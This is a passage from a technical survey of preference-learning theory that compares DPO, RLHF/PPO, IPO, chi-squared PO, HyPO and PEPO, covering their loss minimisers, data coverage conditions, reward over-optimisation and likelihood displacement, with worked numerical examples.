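$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss depends on the trained policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the preferred and rejected responses. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to any other response. As Wills and colleagues note, both responses can become less probable even while the ratio shifts towards the preferred one.

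Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under the reference policy. The dataset holds one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The table shows this loss for several policies with $\beta = 0.1$.

| $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (unseen) | DPO loss |
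|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.406 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 0.406 |
| 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.999 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last two policies both minimise the loss. One always produces the preferred response, while the other, Xu and colleagues' counterexample, produces the unseen response nine times out of ten. Even before the loss reaches its minimum, a lower value does not reliably indicate a better policy. The policy in the fourth row has a lower loss than the one in the second but hardly ever produces the preferred response.

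This does not depend on the zero in the reference policy. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a reference policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest wherever the rejected response has a probability near zero, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

### PPO's solutions as a subset of DPO's

Xu and colleagues turn their example into a theorem. Let $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ be the policies obtainable by fitting a reward model to the dataset and then maximising the KL-regularised objective exactly. Let $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$ be the policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same dataset. They prove that $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$, so DPO has every solution that PPO has, and some others.

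The first half of the proof follows from the derivation of DPO. A policy has the same loss as its implicit reward, and a reward function has the same loss as its best policy. The two losses therefore have the same minimum, and if a reward model reaches it, so does that model's best policy.

In the counterexample, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach it. The best policy for any reward is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential, so it gives $y_3$ zero probability, as the reference policy does. In Xu and colleagues' conference slides, a flawed reward model scores the three responses at 1, 0 and 10. PPO still gives $y_3$ zero probability, because any positive probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

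The first half is sound, and it implies, as Xu and colleagues point out, that DPO can also produce any PPO policy that exploits an error in the reward model. The claim that DPO has *more* solutions is weaker, because it relies on a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token, so the probabilities are never exactly zero.

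Suppose then that the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and the other two 0.4995 each. The formula that recovers a reward from its best policy shows which reward would make (0.1, 0, 0.9) optimal:

$$r(y_3) - r(y_1) = \beta\log\frac{0.9}{0.001} - \beta\log\frac{0.1}{0.4995} \approx 8.4\,\beta$$

The reward model must also score $y_2$ far below $y_1$ (infinitely far, if $y_2$ is to have no probability), which fitting the comparison does anyway. Nothing in the data contradicts the high score for $y_3$, so this reward model fits the data as well as any other. With this reward model, perfectly optimised PPO would reach the same policy as DPO. When $\beta = 0.1$, overrating the unseen response by only 0.84 is enough.

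The same reasoning works for any dataset. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, any policy that does the same is the best policy for its own implicit reward. If such a policy minimises the DPO loss, its implicit reward minimises the reward model's loss, so the policy is a solution for both methods. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* proves the equivalence in a similar way, provided the reward model's loss has a minimiser. So with a softmax policy and an unrestricted reward model, the two methods have the same solutions.

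### Where training ends up

The methods can still differ in which of these solutions training reaches. Suppose the policy is a table with a separate score for each response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The score of $y_3$ cancels out of the ratio between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so gradient descent on the DPO loss never changes it. Each step raises the score of $y_1$ and lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount. Starting from (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001), the policy moves towards (1, 0, 0), and the unseen response $y_3$ becomes less probable.

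A tabular reward model behaves the same way. If all its scores start at zero, the score of $y_3$ stays there, halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The best policy for these scores is the policy that DPO has when its margin equals the reward difference, so with tables both methods fill the gap in the data identically.

Even so, an unseen response can gain probability. Suppose the reference policy is (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), with $y_2$ the rejected response as before. When training has made $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally probable, at 0.447 each, the unseen response has risen from 0.05 to 0.105, because the rejected response has lost more probability than the preferred one has gained and the unseen response receives the difference. PPO with the tabular reward model would produce the same rise.

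A neural network uses the same parameters to score every response, so a training step on one preference pair also changes the scores of responses that appear in no pair. Xu and colleagues test this with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using small neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They fix one best response for each prompt and generate a random set of preferences that covers only some of the pairs. Under DPO, the probability of one uncovered response rises from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gives high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO gives them low probability and learns the optimal policy.

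Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it samples, but the penalty is too small to be the whole explanation. Raising a response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 adds $\beta\log(0.23/0.11)$ to the penalty each time the policy produces it, which is only 0.07 units of reward when $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model had overrated the response by more than a little, PPO would probably have raised it too. More likely, the reward network's errors were small compared with the scores it gave to the best responses, while the policy network generalised less well from the same pairs. The experiment shows that DPO can favour a response for which it has no evidence and that PPO can get the right answer from a flawed reward model, but not that PPO generally will. PPO can also try all eight responses in this experiment, whereas with a language model it has to search a much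 larger set.

Cho and colleagues also observed a shift towards responses outside the data, in a task with four prompts and four responses to each.

### Pairs with a single label

Even for the pairs it contains, a finite dataset can leave undecided how strongly labellers prefer one response to the other. If they always prefer the same one, the Bradley-Terry model can match them only with an infinite reward difference, and the shared optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero for any $\beta$. Few real preferences are that one-sided, but they can easily look so in a small sample. A single label is always unanimous, and if 80% of labellers prefer one response, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time.

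*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates the effect with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one label for each pair: $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $a$ over $c$. With 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on a policy that always produces $a$, for every value of $\beta$ tested. The probability of a response that never wins goes to zero. According to the paper, this is likely to be much more common in real data, because most responses in a small dataset appear only once or twice and may never win.

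When the labels are unanimous, $\beta$ in DPO still determines how far the policy has moved at any given margin, but the margin keeps growing for as long as training continues. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, conclude that $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but cannot prevent it.

Fisch and colleagues work out exactly which policies minimise the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy minimises the loss if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero. Training approaches such a policy only in the limit. The probabilities of the preferred responses can be arbitrarily small, so the minimisers include policies that almost never produce any response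 in the dataset. They argue that this simplified case is closer to practice than it looks, since real datasets have one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

They also work out which unseen responses would become more probable in a *bag-of-words model*, a policy that draws every token independently of the others. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally probable initially. The preferred response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". The two responses differ in one word, so training makes "cat" more probable and "dog" less probable wherever they occur. When "cat" is 400 times as probable as "dog", the probability of "cat cat cat" has risen from 0.016 to 0.75. The probability of the preferred response has fallen from 0.016 to 0.002, while the DPO loss, with $\beta = 0.1$, has improved from 0.69 to 0.44.

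Fisch and colleagues prove the general result that training moves probability from the preferred response to strings that repeat the token that most distinguishes that response from the rejected one. A real language model can make "cat" more probable after "the" without making it more probable everywhere, so its probability need not move to such strings. But the example shows that training can favour an unseen response that nobody would think of including in a dataset.

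### What a separate reward model changes

A reward model has the same problem with unanimous labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* argues that RLHF is more robust in practice because reward models end up underfitted. Developers regularise them, which keeps the scores finite.

When the reward difference is finite, $\beta$ affects the optimal policy again. Suppose reward training ends with the preferred response scoring 3 higher than the other, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. Between these two responses, the optimal policy produces the preferred one 95% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 73% with $\beta = 3$. Running PPO for longer won't push the policy beyond that, because the reward no longer changes. DPO reaches the same probabilities when its margin is 3, but further training keeps increasing the margin.

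The paper acknowledges that DPO can be stopped early. The advantage of RLHF is that one decides how far to trust the labels before training the policy, so the decision doesn't depend on when policy training ends. However, a finite reward doesn't guarantee a moderate policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same reward difference of 3 leaves the rejected response with a probability of about $10^{-13}$.

Fisch and colleagues tested whether an explicit reward model helps without sampling new responses. Their method, *reward model distillation*, first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then trains the policy on a fixed set of responses. A squared loss pulls the margin for each pair towards the reward model's score difference for that pair. If the pairs cover every prompt and response, the result is the RLHF optimum for that reward model. The target margins are finite because the score differences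 are finite.

In the main experiment, an "oracle" reward model relabelled 30,000 comparisons between summaries and later scored the final policies. Fisch and colleagues varied the share of comparisons in which the longer summary won, from 20% to 80%. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries, so the datasets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

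On a dialogue dataset without this artificial bias, the differences were much smaller. The best version, which used an ensemble of reward models, won 65.8% of comparisons against the supervised model, and DPO won 64.2%. In the summarisation experiment, some members of the ensemble had learned from subsets with the opposite length bias, which helps to explain the ensemble's success on misleading data. The results support the idea that an explicit reward model makes training more robust to skewed comparisons, but they are weaker evidence that diverging margins ruin an ordinary DPO run. Model selection in the summarisation experiment also used a validation set, which would tend to exclude the most degenerate policies.

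### What IPO repairs

IPO removes the divergence by giving each margin a finite target of one half, so the penalty strength $\beta$ again controls how far the policy moves. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and every label favours the first, IPO's optimal policy produces the first response 51% of the time with $\beta = 10$, 62% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$.

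Fisch and colleagues point out that because IPO uses the same target margin for every pair, a new label that confirms a ranking can shrink the gap between two responses. Suppose the data say that $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$. IPO gives each pair a margin of one half, which puts $a$ ahead of $c$ by 1. If we add a label that says $a$ beats $c$, that pair also has a target of one half, and the best compromise puts $a$ ahead of $c$ by only two thirds. This makes sense for a method that estimates win probabilities, but it would be strange for one that estimates how good each response is.

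The IPO loss still leaves the probabilities of unseen responses undetermined. An appendix to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* gives an example with a uniform reference policy over three responses and data that contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$. If $y_1$ is preferred in every comparison and $\beta = 1$, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, including (0.42, 0.25, 0.33) and (0.06, 0.04, 0.90). The paper's proof that IPO has a single optimum assumes that the policy that generated the data can produce every response that the reference policy can.

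Cho and colleagues' alternative, Bounded-DPO, has the opposite strengths. In the DPO loss, it replaces the trained policy's probability for the rejected response with a weighted average of that probability and the reference policy's. The average can't fall to zero, so lowering the rejected response's probability reduces the loss only by a limited amount, and any further reduction has to come from raising the preferred response's probability. With a single pair, the only minimiser gives the preferred response a probability of 1. This rules out the policy with 0.9 on an unseen response, but the minimiser is the same for every $\beta$, so the optimum again ignores the reference policy.

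### How PPO exploits its reward model

PPO has its own problem with unfamiliar text, called over-optimisation. When it searches for responses with high scores, it also finds some that the reward model scores too highly. Xu and colleagues cite erroneous and needlessly complex outputs as common results.

The KL penalty discourages this kind of exploitation, but it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose that a peculiar type of response makes up one in a million under the reference policy, and that the reward model overrates it at 1.5 and gives everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward produces the peculiar type 77% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, it does so only 0.2% of the time. The type takes half the probability when its reward is $\beta\log 10^6$, which is 1.38 with $\beta = 0.1$.

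These figures describe the optimum, which PPO may never reach because it learns only from responses it samples. A run that drew 100,000 responses from the reference policy would have about a 10% chance of including one of the peculiar type. The policy is more likely to reach the optimum gradually, through less extreme responses that each score a little better than the last. PPO therefore has some accidental protection from the reward model's worst errors, but training for longer can make the policy worse.

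*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on its labels, optimised against them, and then checked the outcome with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, optimising too hard eventually lowered the gold score. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula describes the rise and fall:

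$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Whatever their values, the formula implies that the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same pattern appears. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score. The formula above fitted win rate against KL divergence with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for this exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still cites the two studies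 together for the inverted U.

The study of DPO also hints at what the policies were exploiting. Smaller models, and models with less room to depart from the reference policy, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. If longer responses win more often in the data, such a model may learn to write responses longer than any the labellers saw. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

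## How much of the response space the comparisons must cover

A preference dataset can't contain every response, so the practical question is how much it can leave out. Learning theorists answer with *coverage*, which compares the probability that a policy $\pi$ gives each response with the probability that $\mu$, the distribution behind the dataset, gives it. The data cover a policy with constant $C$ if

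$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

The ratio limits how much the average error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response, which it overrates by 2, and that response makes up 0.1% of the data. The average squared error on the data is 0.004. A policy that produces the response half the time has a ratio of 500 on it, and the reward model's average squared error on that policy's responses is 500 times as large, or 2.

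### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover. *Global coverage* requires one constant that works for all policies. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, and *single-policy coverage* only for the policy one hopes to match. For example, the data might come from a reference policy that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001.

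| Coverage | Policy with the largest ratio | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always produces C | 1,000 |
| Local, KL divergence up to 0.1 | Produces C 3.75% of the time | 37.5 |
| Single-policy, for a target that produces A 90% and B 10% of the time | The target itself | 1.5 |

The global constant is one divided by the probability of the rarest response, because some policy produces only that response. For 100-token responses, the constant is at least as large as the number of possible responses, about $10^{470}$. A guarantee that depends on the constant in this form is therefore useless for a language model.

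### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy generated the responses. They also assume that both methods learn the reward with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the data. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

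Even so, DPO can fail. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of one half each and never produces $y_3$. All three have a true reward of 0, so the shared optimum is the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy with probabilities of 0.452, 0.452 and 0.095 has an implicit reward of −0.01 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. These rewards are close to the true value of 0, and the difference between them is exactly right, so the policy has the lowest possible DPO loss. Yet it produces $y_3$ almost one time in ten, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

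When both implicit rewards are too low by $e$, the missing probability is $1 - \exp(-e/\beta)$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ an error of 0.1 would move 63% of the probability to other responses. This construction requires neither unanimous labels nor a large reward error on the data, unlike the three-response counterexample of Xu and colleagues. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even when training exactly minimises its average loss.

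A small DPO loss does not bound the KL divergence, because the loss is averaged over responses in the dataset, while the divergence is averaged over responses from the trained policy. The divergence is infinite in this example only because the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability, which a softmax would not do. If the reference probability of $y_3$ is one in a million, the same policy has a KL divergence of about 1, which lowers its objective by 0.10 when $\beta = 0.1$. The objective would fall further if $y_3$ were a bad response. Song and colleagues prove that, with global coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most of the order of $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This result assumes that the policy can fit the reward. When it can't, even global coverage may not be enough.

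For RLHF the corresponding bound is $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, given one more assumption: the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy that maximises the penalised score does at least as well as the reference policy. It can gain at most $2R'$ in reward, so its KL penalty can't exceed $2R'$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

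The data then need to cover only the policies inside that ball. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) likewise summarises the result as a global coverage condition for offline DPO and a local one for online RLHF.

However, the KL ball can be very large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20, and a policy inside the ball can put 30% of its probability on a response that has probability $10^{-30}$ under the reference policy. In that case, local coverage is hardly better than global coverage. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still allow an exponentially large ratio, but assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

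The limit on scores gives RLHF better protection than this. Under the formula for the shared optimum, no response can become more than $\exp(2R'/\beta)$ times as probable as before, which is about $5\times10^8$ here. The response that started at $10^{-30}$ therefore stays below $10^{-21}$. DPO could give it a probability of 0.095, which corresponds to an implicit reward of 6.7, far outside the range allowed to the reward model. The separation therefore comes largely from limiting one method's rewards and not the other's. Song and colleagues say that RLHF would fail on the same example if the score for $y_3$ could grow without limit. They defend assuming a limit because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, and DPO has no equivalent step.

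### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

If unlimited implicit rewards are the trouble, one remedy is to discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds the limit. Nobody can search a neural network's policies in this way, so Song and colleagues add the KL divergence to the loss as a penalty. Their hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) repeats three steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of pairs from the dataset.
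2. Sample responses from the current policy and use them to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy.
3. Update the policy to reduce the loss plus $\lambda$ times that divergence.

The fresh responses need no labels, so HyPO has no reward model or value function. Unlike DPO, it has to generate text during training.

On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO beat DPO at both model sizes.

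| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. Over five epochs of training, HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference policy. The general chat experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained only its last four layers. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

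HyPO and DPO use the same loss on the preference pairs, so the experiment isolates the effect of the penalty on fresh samples fairly well. It doesn't vary the data's coverage, so it supports the theorem only indirectly. HyPO had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's learned reward function may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward, a possibility their theory does not address.

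### Why the KL penalty is too weak for single-policy coverage

It would be better still if the data had to cover only one good policy. Offline reinforcement learning research obtains such guarantees through *pessimism*, which means choosing by the lowest value consistent with the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains this with a choice among a few actions. Suppose the data put the value of action A between 0.65 and 0.75, and that of the rarely tried action B between 0.4 and 1.4. A learner that compares midpoints picks B, while a pessimistic learner compares lower limits and picks A. Whatever the pessimistic learner picks is worth at least 0.65, and A is worth at most 0.75, so its pick is at most 0.10 worse than A, however poor the data on B are.

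The KL penalty isn't pessimistic enough for this. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12 \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL and chi-squared divergences are about equal for small changes in probability. Raising the probability of one of two responses from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.02 on either measure. Raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.88 but a chi-squared divergence of 19.8. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) makes the same point about the theory, that KL regularisation is worse in the worst case but the difference is small if the policies can't move far from the reference.

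The chi-squared divergence suits the problem because it limits how far a reward model's errors carry over to a new policy. If $e(y)$ is the error and the reference policy generated the data, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

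Here $C^\pi$ is a less strict measure of coverage that uses the average ratio instead of the largest. Penalising the chi-squared divergence thus discourages a policy from moving towards responses where the reward model may be wrong.

To avoid needing a reward model, Huang and colleagues combine the chi-squared penalty with some KL penalty. With chi-squared alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, so the reward can't always be recovered from the policy. With both penalties it can, and the only change to DPO's margin is that $z + \log z$ replaces $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The method, $\chi$PO, also clips the margin to a fixed range.

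The combined penalty greatly limits how much more likely a rare response can become. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, with the KL penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of an overrated type of response rose from one in a million to 77%. With the combined penalty, it rises only about 13-fold, to 0.0013%. The combined penalty would limit an excellent response of the same rarity just as much.

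$\chi$PO guarantees that, with high probability, the trained policy's reward falls short of a target policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$, where $\pi^*$ is the target and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The guarantee requires data from the reference policy, Bradley-Terry labels, bounded rewards, and a model that can represent the optimum of the combined objective, but the policy need not be tabular. This rate also depends on choosing $\beta$ to suit the target's coverage, which is normally unknown. Without that knowledge, the bound is proportional to $C^{\pi^*}/\sqrt{n}$, so a target with twice the coverage constant $C^{\pi^*}$ may need four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

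A further condition limits the differences between implicit rewards under every policy in the class. In the example of indifferent labellers, the policy that gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.095 still has the lowest possible loss under $\chi$PO, because the ratios for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal and cancel. The condition rules this policy out because its implicit reward for $y_3$ is about 9,500 if the reference probability is one in a million. That reward doesn't affect a loss computed only on dataset pairs. Huang and colleagues say that one can measure and control the range of implicit rewards in practice, for instance by clipping.

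Adding a supervised loss to DPO is a simpler way to seek the same protection, but Huang and colleagues show that this method's guarantee fails unless the set of available policies is convex, which it is not for language models. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts $\chi$PO to corrupted or private labels by replacing its logarithmic loss with a squared loss on preference probabilities.

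### PEPO: when nobody knows where the data came from

Public datasets often break the condition that the reference policy generated the responses. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its pessimism on disagreement among several models. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small sets of added weights and a slightly reduced target margin. It then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response, after a correction for each prompt, and rescaling.

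Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.05, 0.35). Leaving out the correction, the minima are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a combined policy of (0.80, 0.07, 0.13). The third response, which is likely only under the second policy, falls from 0.35 under that policy to 0.13. One can sample whole responses from this combination without computing the rescaling factor by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. This takes more draws the more the policies disagree, so Barla and colleagues used a faster token-by-token approximation in their main experiments.

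PEPO's guarantee depends only on single-policy coverage and requires no knowledge of the data distribution, but the proof applies only to the tabular case. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which makes it vacuous for a language model. The number of policies required also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. Ten prompts with ten responses each would need 35 policies for 95% confidence, and 100-token responses would need more than 7,500. In the experiments, two or three policies worked best.

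So the theorem doesn't explain those results, which are still good. Against the initial Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, $\chi$PO won 70.7%, and DPO with a supervised loss won 69.7%. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each method was judged at its best epoch. Plain DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined sharply, while PEPO with enough policies levelled off. PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single trained model, so it fits only at the end of a training pipeline.

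| Method | Coverage in the guarantee | Condition on the source of the responses | Policies covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Global | Reference policy | General, if the implicit reward is accurate on the data |
| RLHF with bounded scores | Local | Reference policy | General, if the reward model is accurate on the data and optimisation is exact |
| $\chi$PO | Single-policy | Reference policy | General, if implicit rewards are bounded and the model can represent the optimum |
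| DPO with a supervised loss | Single-policy | A known policy must approximate the source | Convex classes only |
| PEPO | Single-policy | None | Tabular only |

Barla and colleagues describe a method that handles both an unknown source and general policy classes as the main open problem.

### Learning about responses outside the data

These definitions treat every response as a separate case, but a neural network can learn about one response from another. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, each described by two features: $y_1 = (1, 0)$, $y_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $y_3 = (0, 1)$. Let the reward be the first feature plus ten times the second (the paper swaps the two weights, which would make $y_3$ the worst response). The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10. From comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$, a linear model can learn that the second feature is worth 9 more than the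 first, and so infer that $y_3$ is best without seeing it. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.99. In a linear model, global coverage requires only that the data cover both features, as they do here.

A larger simulation used 100 responses with 16 features each and drew 10,000 comparisons from 50 of them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more probable, although it never appeared in the data. A later version had no features, and its data covered half of 500 responses. DPO made the uncovered half more probable on average, but the increase did not depend on a response's quality.

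*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss gives no direct signal in favour of a good response that the data omit, so any improvement on such responses has to come from generalisation. The paper's theorem makes a stronger claim, that a gradient step on the loss leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if it never appears in the comparisons. This seems to contradict both results above, but the proof assumes that each response's log-ratio can change independently. It therefore leaves out the two indirect ways in which training changes an unseen response's probability, through shared parameters and through the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

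### Which responses to collect

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the preferred or the rejected response in each pair deserves more effort. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a separate reward model ranking five responses to each prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before preference training.

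| Best response preferred; quality of the rejected one | Win rate | Worst response rejected; quality of the preferred one | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | Best | 36.5% |
| Low | 34.5% | High | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | Medium | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | Low | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. Because a better preferred response also widens the gap between the two, a further test changed only the gap and kept the preferred responses identical. That shifted the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The benefits did not extend to every skill, as every version of DPO training on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, lowered the score on a test of instruction following.

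They explain the asymmetry with a formula for the DPO optimum, in which $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The experiments are better evidence than the formula, which assumes that the preferred and rejected responses in a pair are independent. That is not true of real comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives A a probability of 0.88, but the DPO loss is lowest at 0.73.

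The first priority in building a dataset is therefore to include responses as good as those the model should learn to give, because DPO has no direct way to discover them. Rejected responses needn't be as good, but the coverage results suggest choosing some that represent mistakes the model might drift towards. Sampling alone can miss rare mistakes. In 60,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy, a type of response with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear about 12 times, and one with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear at all. Dataset builders can add such responses deliberately, or the training method can sample from the model and penalise its drift, as HyPO does.

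These aims conflict over where the responses should come from. Drawing both responses in each pair from the reference policy satisfies the conditions for $\chi$PO's guarantee, but it limits the preferred responses to what that model can already produce. Using better responses from people or a stronger model removes that limit but means giving up the guarantee. This is probably justified, because the quality of the preferred responses made such a large difference in Pan and colleagues' experiments, provided the developer checks samples from the trained model as well as its loss.

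## Likelihood displacement: when preferred responses become less probable

A developer who watches the log-probabilities during a DPO run will probably expect those of the preferred responses to rise. Often they fall, even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers the preference loss but leaves the preferred responses with a lower average log-probability than before:

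$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one with −44, and training lowers them to −45 and −52. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin grows from 0 to 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, although the preferred response is a twentieth as probable as before. In the earlier example, which had the same starting values, the preferred response became more probable, but the loss was higher, at 0.55.

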